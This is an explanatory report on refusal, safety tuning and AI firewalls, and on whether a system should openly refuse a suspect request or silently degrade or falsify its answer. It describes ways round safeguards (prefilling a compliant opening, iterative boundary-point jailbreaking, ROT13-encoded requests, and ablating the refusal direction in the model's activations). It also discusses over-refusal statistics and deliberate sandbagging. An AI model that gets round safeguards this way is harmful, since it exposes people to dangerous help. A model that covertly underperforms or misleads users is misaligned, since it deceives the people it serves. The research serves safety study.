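# Safety tuning and AI firewalls: where to build refusal and misdirection, and what they do to accuracy

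## What refusal, misdirection and AI firewalls are

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to text. A refusal is a reply that openly declines all or part of a request. Companies that offer these models do not want them to fulfil every request, because a model that can explain chemistry or write software can also help somebody make a poison or break into a computer. A developer can train the model further to decline such requests, which is called safety tuning. A developer can also add a filter, a separate component that inspects the model's input or output and can pass, block, change or reroute it. Security companies sell these filters as "AI firewalls".

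Either place can also produce misdirection instead of an open refusal. Misdirection is an answer that looks helpful but is deliberately useless, evasive or wrong. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try again in different words, but may not realize this after a plausible wrong answer. However, someone who asked in good faith may get the same wrong answer.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone who has just eaten wild mushrooms asks a cooking app's assistant how soon a person would feel ill after eating a death cap. The answer, usually six to twelve hours, is in any good field guide. The question is harmless, though a poisoner might ask it in the same words.

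The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A user's question goes to the whole system, which may include a filter.

The app first joins the question to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the app's developer wrote and the user does not normally see. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, writes this as r = f(s, u), where the model f produces a response r from the system prompt s and the user's text u. The system prompt is the easiest place to build in refusal, since one sentence telling the model not to discuss poisons may be enough. A different sentence could tell it to answer such questions vaguely or wrongly.

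The input filter, if there is one, examines the question next, before the main model does. The app's developer may supply this filter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends screening user input with a small, cheap model in its guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*. The filter can block the question, send it to another model or trigger a change in the instructions. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Anthropic does this to prevent harmful output, but the same mechanism could be used to add an instruction to mislead.

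The model then generates its answer piece by piece. It may decline in its own words because its training made that likely or because of an instruction in the system prompt. If a developer had trained the model to give false answers about poisons, the misdirection would happen at this step, without any other component.

An output filter may inspect the answer before the user reads it or while it streams onto the screen. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic design in which the filter replaces a blocked answer with a stock apology. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) adds finer actions: masking part of the text, redirecting the user to a safe response, or alerting staff without blocking anything. A filter that can replace a paragraph with an apology can also replace "six hours" with "thirty minutes", and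 only the operator's choice prevents this.

A program that calls a model can receive a refusal in several forms. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three. If the model itself refuses, the program receives ordinary text. If a classifier intervenes during the answer, the program receives a successful response with a field marking it as a refusal, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it. If the input fails a validation check, the program receives an error code. Microsoft also returns an error code when its filter classifies a prompt as unsafe. Anthropic also offers fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that the response names the model that answered, so the user can find out about the switch.

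Some refusals depend on who is asking as well as what they ask. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection that runs offline after the conversation. The model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

### Training, weights and activations

A chat model starts with pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other data through a network for weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer or refuse questions. Developers teach it to do both in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples, and to teach refusal they pair dangerous requests with the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training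 procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in areas such as mathematics, from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Either method can teach a model to refuse or to give wrong answers, depending on what the examples contain and what the reward favours.

All of this training acts on the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. The weights stay fixed while the finished model runs and are the same for every user. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on the way to its answer. Anthropic says the model normally discards them after use. The death cap question produces a different pattern of activations from a request for a soup recipe. A probe, which is a very small classifier, can check these patterns for signs of harmful content with almost no extra computation.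 Safety tuning may affect answers on any subject because it changes the weights, which a probe or filter leaves unchanged.

### Thresholds and their two errors

Most filters contain a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It typically returns a score, such as an estimated probability p that a request is harmful, and the developer chooses a threshold τ. The filter blocks the request if p ≥ τ and passes it otherwise. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, which can discard a legitimate email (a false positive) or let spam into the inbox (a false negative). Moving the threshold changes how many of each occur. In an AI filter, a false positive is a false refusal, which blocks an acceptable request. It is easy to confuse which thresholds are stricter. Abdulkadir called a filter "mild" when it replaced answers scoring 0.5 or more and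 "strict" when it replaced only those scoring 0.8 or more, although the second setting lets more through.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both errors on a whole system. They placed Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, in front of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of their 970 test prompts, 720 were labelled harmful and 250 were harmless but alarmingly worded. Alone, the small model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and left 1.2% of the harmless ones unanswered. With Jev screening the input at a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and left 10.8% of the harmless ones unanswered. Jev blocked 24 of the 27 harmless prompts that got no answer.

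No single threshold would have removed both errors, because Jev gave the harmless question "What is suicide?" a higher score (0.59) than the harmful question "How do I snipe a local politician?" (0.47). Any threshold low enough to stop the second question also stops the first. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried letting the model answer prompts scoring between 0.3 and 0.9 and having Jev check the answers. This changed the balance between the errors but removed neither, as the system answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and left 4.0% of harmless ones unanswered.

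Their test set held almost three harmful prompts for each harmless one. Real traffic probably contains far more harmless requests than harmful ones, which makes false positives matter more than the percentages suggest. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches every harmful request but also blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop 100 harmful and 999 harmless requests out of 100,000. Anthropic's billing rules show some of this problem in a live service. As of September 2026, the company charged for refusals that arrive before any output only in three categories where it measured few false positives, including biology. Cybersecurity was not one of the three, and Anthropic warns that benign security work can trigger a refusal.

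Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, but no one can guarantee perfect filtering for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a computable filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets that condition, but a ban on all programs that would ever delete a file does not, because no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it would. The theorem doesn't establish how often real filters err.

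### Four answers that look alike

The table lists four replies to the person who has eaten the mushrooms. None gives the right answer, and each fails for a different reason.

| Kind of answer | What the user reads | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about poisonous mushrooms." | A policy forbids the answer |
| Abstention | "I don't know how soon the symptoms start." | The model lacks the knowledge |
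| Hallucination | "Symptoms start within thirty minutes." | The model made an error that nobody intended |
| Misdirection | "Symptoms start within thirty minutes." | Somebody set the system up to answer such questions wrongly |

Refusal and abstention both leave the user without an answer and aware of it. A system refuses when it isn't allowed to answer, and abstains when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The same wording can be used for both, as in "I'm not able to answer that." If a developer trains a model to say "I don't know" about something it could answer correctly, the reply is evasion and belongs with misdirection rather than abstention.

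A hallucination and a misdirection can be the same false sentence, word for word. They differ in whether the people who built or ran the system intended the falsehood, so the distinction does not require the model to have intentions of its own. Evidence of that intention is in the training examples, the system prompt or the filter's settings, which users can seldom inspect. The distinction makes no difference to the person who ate the mushrooms. Anyone who believes the sentence and feels well after an hour may decide not to go to hospital, whereas a false refusal would at least have led them to look elsewhere.

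One awkward case falls between the two. A developer might train a model to mislead poisoners, and the model might then mislead mushroom pickers as well, which the developer did not intend. It seems best to call this misdirection of the wrong person, the counterpart of a false refusal. Anyone who checked the model's factual accuracy from outside, though, would record it as another false statement.

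Automated measurement has a similar problem. Cognetti and Krishnamachari identified the model's refusals by searching for 14 stock patterns, and the search counted a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. One of them read 40 of the replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. A misleading reply contains no apology, so such a search would record it as an answer. Commercial filters don't solve the problem of false answers either. In TechTarget's *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert describes a hallucination as harmless to the model and its data but dangerous to the human who acts on it.

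### What "AI firewall" covers

The term "firewall" comes from network security, where it means a barrier that inspects traffic and blocks what its rules forbid. It is used loosely for language models. TechTarget quotes an industry analyst who says vendors have not settled on a name and classifies the products as "model protection". Estimates of the market range from $30 million to $260 million.

Products with the same name do different things. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, added content moderation to its Firewall for AI in August 2025, the product checked only prompts, using Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a language model that serves as a filter). Radwan and Deschamps explain in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that keyword lists were too easy to bypass and ignored context. Akamai, a competitor, also sells a Firewall for AI, and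 its *Protect your AI apps* describes checks on both prompts and responses. Cloudflare has since renamed its product AI Security for Apps. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, who work for a vendor, extend the idea to a single control point that also limits how fast users can send requests and verifies their identity.

In this report, an "AI firewall" or "filter" is a separate component that inspects a model's text or activations and can pass, block, change or reroute a request or an answer. It may use keyword rules, a small classifier or a guard model. Login checks and rate limits are not AI firewalls in this sense, because they do not depend on what the user asked.

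Wang and colleagues list leaving the model's weights unchanged as an advantage of filters. Safety tuning changes the weights, and the model uses the same weights to refuse a poisoner and to answer a worried mushroom picker, so tuning could also affect the answers to harmless questions. One question is whether a general-purpose model can learn when to refuse or mislead, given how much harmless and harmful requests overlap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which is some reason to think a model can learn when to refuse. Another question is whether teaching a model to refuse or mislead makes it state more falsehoods to the people it was supposed to help.

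## Choosing what the system does with a request it should not fulfil

Before training a model or setting up a filter, a developer has to decide what the system should do with a suspect request. It can refuse, answer in part, hand the request to a weaker model, quietly give a worse answer, or give a false one. Any of these may frustrate an attacker, but they differ more in how they affect someone whose acceptable request the system flagged by mistake.

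### Five possible responses

In the earlier example, a person who has eaten wild mushrooms asks how soon the symptoms of death cap poisoning begin. The system might mistake this person for a poisoner.

If the system refuses, the person knows to ring a doctor or open a field guide. Safe completion means answering the harmless part of the request and openly leaving out the rest. Here the system might tell the person to go to hospital at once, even without symptoms, and add that it won't say how long the poison takes to act. The mushroom picker loses very little, and a poisoner doesn't learn how long a victim would suspect nothing. A toxicologist who needed the timing would lose as much as under a refusal.

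Anthropic uses fallback to a less capable model for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published just after the release, says that requests the classifiers link to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic tells the user. The older model would presumably know when death cap symptoms start, so the mushroom picker would lose nothing. One reader commented below the essay that Fable 5 had switched models while checking the mathematics in a machine learning preprint, and that the work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch. Fallback therefore suits requests where the danger comes from the strongest model's extra ability. It gives little protection if the weaker model can do the same harm.

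Silent degradation means deliberately lowering the quality of an answer without telling the user. The mushroom picker might read that symptoms vary and that many mushroom poisonings are mild. Both statements are true, but neither helps someone who may have eaten a death cap. Silent degradation is a form of misdirection because the answer appears to be the system's best effort. Active misdirection gives the user false information, such as "symptoms start within thirty minutes".

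| Response | What an attacker learns | What a wrongly flagged honest user suffers | Can that user notice and complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | This wording failed | Delay, and the trouble of looking elsewhere | Yes |
| Safe completion | Which part the system withholds | Loss of the withheld part | Yes, because the answer mentions the omission |
| Fallback with notice | This wording triggered a classifier | A weaker answer, which may be good enough | Yes |
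| Silent degradation | Little, without a normal answer to compare | Poor work that looks like the system's best | Rarely |
| Active misdirection | Nothing true, if the attacker believes the answer | A false belief, and whatever the user does because of it | Often only after acting on it |

People consider the last two rows mainly because of the second column. Many automated jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to answer what it should refuse) send large numbers of prompts and use each result to improve the next. The essay on Fable gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly alters prompts according to whether the classifier flagged them. It found jailbreaks that worked across many requests against Anthropic's classifiers. A notice that a safeguard has flagged the request gives such a search a clear signal, but an answer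 that is slightly worse than usual, or code with one subtle bug, is much harder to score automatically.

If a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 51% for fourteen. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do considerably better. Misdirection doesn't make the filter catch more requests, so the chance for ten attempts is still 40%, but the attacker now has ten answers and doesn't know which, if any, are real. This helps the defender, although contradictions between the answers might reveal the deception.

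A false answer lasts longer when it is harder to check. An attacker can run a program and see at once whether it works, while testing a recipe for a toxin may take a laboratory and several weeks. In one case suggested in the essay, which would be especially hard to detect, a model asked to find security holes could pretend to search and report only trivial ones, or none. An attacker could hardly distinguish this from an honest search that found nothing. Misdirection that is hard for an attacker to detect is generally also hard for an honest user to detect, so a company checking its own software in this way might leave a serious hole open.

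What the last column shows also affects the developer. According to the essay, complaints about visible flags helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. Users can't report a false flag they never see, so a filter that silently degrades answers could stay inaccurate for a long time. It could also spread to new subjects without anyone outside the company noticing, because users couldn't tell a wider filter from a model that had become worse.

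### How many of the flagged people are innocent

The comparison so far leaves out how often the system flags legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Both rates are assumptions, and the discussion of building filters covers where the second comes from.

The filter flags 95 of the 100 malicious requests (0.95 × 100) and about 500 of the 999,900 innocent ones (0.0005 × 999,900). About 84% of the roughly 595 flagged requests are therefore innocent, even though the filter wrongly flags only one innocent request in 2,000.

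For other figures, let m be the share of all requests that are malicious, c the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and w the share of innocent requests that it wrongly flags. Then

innocent share of flagged requests = (1 − m)w / [(1 − m)w + mc].

The next table repeats the calculation with malicious requests a hundred times as common.

| Out of 1,000,000 requests | 100 malicious | 10,000 malicious |
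|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests flagged | 95 | 9,500 |
| Malicious requests missed | 5 | 500 |
| Innocent requests flagged | about 500 | 495 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 84% | 5% |

If each request comes from a different person, refusal annoys 500 innocent people in the first case, while misdirection deliberately gives them bad information. Both policies stop 95 malicious requests and let five through. The advantage of misdirection comes later, because some attackers who would have tried again after a refusal leave with a wrong answer instead.

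Let B be the average benefit of misleading an attacker instead of refusing, and H the average harm of misleading an innocent person instead of refusing. If benefits and harms simply add up, misdirection is better than refusal when 95B is greater than 500H, so B must be more than about five times H. If malicious requests are a hundred times as common, the condition becomes 9,500B greater than 495H, and B only has to be more than about a twentieth of H. Half of the flagged group is innocent when about 526 requests in a million, or roughly one in 1,900, are malicious.

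Between the two cases, the number of innocent people misled falls only from 500 to 495, while the number of attackers misled rises a hundredfold. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms will find misdirection far easier to justify in the second case, but the change will make almost no difference to someone who thinks a company may not deliberately misinform 500 of its customers, whatever it gains.

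To mislead fewer innocent people, an operator might give the false answer only to people whom a second check also flags. If that check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, the operator would mislead about 90 attackers and, on average, 0.25 innocent people. However, two checks that read the same words tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false flags, the operator would still mislead 250 innocent people, nearly three quarters of everyone misled. A second check helps most if it uses different evidence, such as the account's history.

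The 0.05% rate is an average, and false flags presumably fall mostly on people who work close to a dangerous subject, such as pharmacists and security engineers. If all 500 false flags fell among 10,000 questions about poisons and medicines, one in twenty of those questions would get a deliberately wrong answer. A pharmacist who asked twenty such questions a week could expect about one wrong answer every week.

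### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents favour declining openly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith ask for honesty as one of Claude's basic properties. If Claude helps with all or part of a task, it should do its best or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means intentionally giving a lower-quality answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

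Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. Claude's constitution calls this the stance of "a transparent conscientious objector". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary that quotes the passage, considers this a good rule for people too. Withholding reasons can help security. If a model doesn't name the word or topic that caused the refusal, an attacker learns that the attempt failed but gets less information about how to avoid another refusal. An honest user also gets less help in rephrasing the question.

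These rules allow refusal, safe completion and fallback with notice, but not silent degradation or active misdirection. However, Askell and Carlsmith wrote them for Anthropic's general-access models and say that some specialised models don't fully fit. The rules also concern what Claude itself does, whereas a company can weaken an answer from outside by changing the prompt or the activations. Anthropic briefly did something like this with Claude Fable 5, silently limiting its help with developing advanced language models until protests led the company to make the limits visible.

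OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values. One of them is "Be honest and transparent" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and judged the two philosophically and practically similar. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is therefore probably still a fair guide to what the company wants, although it is no longer in force.

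Under that earlier version, the model was not supposed to mislead anyone by default, and withholding important information counted as lying by omission. Two of its examples come close to the choice between refusal and misdirection. In one, a hidden instruction bans the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention that word. The model was supposed to decline to answer, and saying "No" was a violation, with the comment that "the assistant should refuse rather than lie". In the other, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model was supposed to say that it couldn't answer in miles and then give the figure in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counted as misleading the user. By that standard, giving a deliberately weakened answer without saying so would seem to be a much clearer breach.

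The October 2025 text allowed untruthful answers in two cases. The first was as a last resort, to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential or against a user clearly acting in bad faith to extract hidden instructions. This exception covered the secrecy of instructions, and applying it to a person asking about poisons would be a considerable stretch. The second case was broader, because the rule against lying was a default that a developer could override with an explicit instruction. In one example, a bot called Fred claimed not to know which model it was based on because its developer wanted that kept secret. OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead others might still break its usage policies. An app developer who wanted misdirection would have had to check those policies for a prohibition, since the model's own rules did not settle the matter.

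Neither document guarantees what a model will do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour and quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and Carlsmith make a similar admission about Claude. One small but likely failure is that a model says it can't do something when it could but won't. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, which concerns sandbagging-like behaviour in Claude models, begins with a parent doing much the same, telling a small child that there are no raisins left after deciding that the child has had enough. The user knows that no help is coming, as with a refusal, but has a false idea of why and may conclude that no such system can do the task.

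### Whether it is wrong to deceive a suspected attacker

Suppose the system knows that the person asking wants to make a weapon that could kill thousands. If the system refuses, the person learns to reword the request and try again. A convincing false recipe might waste months of work and a good deal of money, and during that time the person is not trying anything else. It is hard to say who has been wronged. Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is hiding, but most people disagree, and many would think it wrong to tell the truth. The person seeking a weapon has no better claim to the truth than the murderer does. Police officers who pose as arms dealers also deceive, and few people object to that in principle.

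This argument is sound, I think most readers would agree, as far as the known weapon-seeker goes.

However, the person at the door has revealed a purpose, while a filter has only the text of a request. With the figures used above, about one flagged request in six is malicious. In the equivalent story, six people come to the door and ask the same question, and five of them are the victim's friends. Lying to all six might still be right if nothing else would save the victim, but it is much harder to defend when one could decline to answer, as a system does when it refuses.

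High enough stakes might justify deception even if it misleads five biologists for every attacker it stops, since one persistent attacker could start an epidemic. But the benefit that counts is only what deception adds to refusal. An operator can also deal with persistence by suspending accounts or reviewing conversations afterwards, as OpenAI's offline detection does, without giving anyone a false answer. These measures are weaker against someone who keeps opening new accounts, and the case for deception is strongest there. Deception may also do more harm than it seems to, since a doctor who receives a false dose could kill a patient with it.

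It is also uncertain how well deception works on the attackers who matter most. One commenter on the Fable essay argued that a state would need only a few hours to learn the pattern of weakened answers and would then treat them as refusals, so only ordinary people would be deceived. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. Neither offered evidence. The answer probably varies by task, depending on how easily an attacker can check the result.

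The remaining objection is that users the filter did not flag are affected too. Once people know that a system sometimes gives deliberately bad answers, they can't tell whether any particular bad answer was deliberate. The essay's author asked friends who do AI safety research whether the silent limits on Fable 5 would affect their work. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use the model at all. This evidence comes from a handful of conversations within a day of the release, but it shows how the policy can deter people who never receive a weakened answer. Keeping the policy secret would prevent this only until somebody discovered it.

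Publishing the policy and limiting its scope might soften the objection. When the essay's author prompted Claude Fable for an opinion, it generated a reply that described narrow, publicly disclosed degradation as defensible and suggested independent audits and a way for verified users to learn when it had affected them. The author cautions that articles Claude had found online probably influenced the reply. Audits could show whether a filter was catching the right requests. Notice to verified users would protect many of the pharmacists and biologists, but probably not someone who has just eaten a mushroom, who is unlikely to have been verified beforehand.

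Training the model itself to deceive also carries a risk. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations might generalise this into caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to lie to suspected poisoners could likewise learn that lying is acceptable in other situations. Training a model to refuse openly avoids that risk, though the model still has to learn which requests to refuse.

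## Training the model itself to refuse

A developer can show a model many examples of what to refuse, or teach it a written policy, but must then rely on the model to apply them to requests nobody foresaw. Models often do this badly, refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words and answering harmful ones phrased in neutral language. Research since 2023 has explained many of these errors and corrected some of them.

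### From refusal pairs to a written policy

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with refusals. In a typical example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the request is "Research ways to make counterfeit money." The reply opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties. Training makes the model more likely to produce this reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

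A model that saw only such pairs would soon refuse almost everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with helpful replies. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful reply).

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the desired reply, so it is large when that probability is low. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. At α = 1, the helpful replies have no influence.

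Each item in preference training contains a request, two replies and a label showing which reply is better. For the counterfeiting request, the better reply might decline and the worse one might describe printing methods. Another item could ask how to recognise a forged banknote and mark a useful answer as better than a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. Developers usually assume that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so if A scores two points higher, people would prefer it about 88% of the time. The developer fits the scores to the labels, then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimization, a variant, omits the reward model and trains the main model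 on the labelled pairs.

Both methods train the model on verdicts without the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that the model has to infer the intended behaviour from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary between answering and refusing in the wrong place. The company's alternative, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the text of the policy. It needs a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers.

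The developer first trains such a model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each request in a safety dataset, the developer puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt and has a model generate a chain of thought and an answer. A second model with access to the policy discards the poor results. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts in the remaining examples and fine-tunes the helpful model on those examples. The example for the counterfeiting request would contain the request, a chain of thought stating that the policy forbids instructions for wrongdoing, and a short refusal. Since the policy appears in the reasoning but no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall it. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that has access to the policy.

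OpenAI published a chain of thought from o1, one of the first models trained in this way. A user had asked how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing him. He had encoded the request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy and refused. A model that reacted only to suspicious words would have found none in the encoded text. OpenAI chose the example, but in its tests o1 also resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts.

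### Rewarding a safe answer

Deliberative alignment still taught models to choose between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail with a request about pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. The user asked for the current, battery type and wire length needed to ignite a small charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, with calculations and a parts list. When the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same figures, o3 refused in one sentence. It had judged the user's apparent intent, which depended on the phrasing, although the danger came from the figures.

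OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one scoring model gives each answer a helpfulness score h and another gives it a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s.

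An answer can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by refusing openly, with good reasons and useful alternatives. The table applies the formula, using scores invented for illustration, to three responses to the same request: o3's answer, a bare refusal, and GPT-5's answer.

| Answer to the ignition request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures and a parts list (o3) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
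| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| No figures, but references to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and an offer of a circuit template without numbers (GPT-5) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the training multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. If it added them instead, o3's answer would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal. The formula does let helpfulness make up for a mild violation, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as strict adherence to the policy. An answer with h = 0.9 and a mild violation that lowers s to 0.8 earns 0.72, more than GPT-5's fully compliant answer earns in the table.

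Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety was otherwise about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for requests of unclear intent and 10 for malicious ones.

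Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition and safety advice at least one point more. The human evaluation is more convincing. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the answers from refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%.

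Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This seems to result from training the model to leave out details, since an answer that goes slightly too far is still mostly general.

### Why models learn the wrong boundary

The problem that these newer methods address appeared in early experiments with refusal pairs. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the ordinary training data of Llama models. A few hundred made the models much safer, but as the number grew, the models increasingly refused harmless requests that looked like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

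*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model that began with "I cannot" went on to refuse, but if an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, it often continued with the harmful content. Some interfaces let users write the start of an answer, and anyone who has a model's weights can do the same.

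The same paper proposed training on replies that begin by complying and then turn into a refusal, so that the model learns to stop after a bad start. Xue and colleagues later tested this on Llama 2, with an attacker supplying the opening words of each reply. The training cut the model's compliance with harmful instructions in a test set called HEx-PHI from 62% to 3%. But the model also refused 51% of school mathematics problems, up from 0.2%, so it had learned to refuse at any point in an answer without getting much better at judging when it should.

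A third finding concerned the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones. This gives a direction d in the space of activations. They then removed the component along d from every activation x,

x′ = x − (x · d)d, with d scaled to length 1,

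and 13 open chat models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding d made the models refuse harmless ones. Anyone with the weights can make such a change permanent, at little cost.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, rather than a single one, as well as whole regions of directions with the same effect. Researchers have also used steering to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

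These three findings suggest how a model can do well on its safety examples without understanding them. It needs some internal signal that a request resembles the harmful examples, and a stock opening that leads into a refusal. Training doesn't force that signal to track the user's purpose rather than the wording of the request, because the two nearly always go together in the training data.

### Refusal triggers

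Xue and colleagues looked for the harmless parts of harmful training examples that a model learns to associate with refusal, which they call refusal triggers. One example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine users and endorse a product. Only the deception is objectionable, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including "Can you help me" and "create a video".

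They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request with as few changes as possible. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the rewritten request, they had it try again. They then produced three more versions, each less similar to the original.

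Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of the harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning with refusals as the only influence (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gave helpful replies more weight, it refused 71% overall and 45% of the least similar rewrites. Similarity inside the model also mattered. In a test on ordinary chat requests, those that a fine-tuned Llama 2 refused produced activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did.

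The remedy is to train the model on these harmless rewrites, each paired with a helpful answer. The training data then includes "create a video" followed by help as well as by refusal, so the model has to rely on what distinguishes the two requests. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 whose refusals other people had removed. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

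| Test | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics refused (GSM-8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Difficult harmless prompts refused (OrBench-H) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
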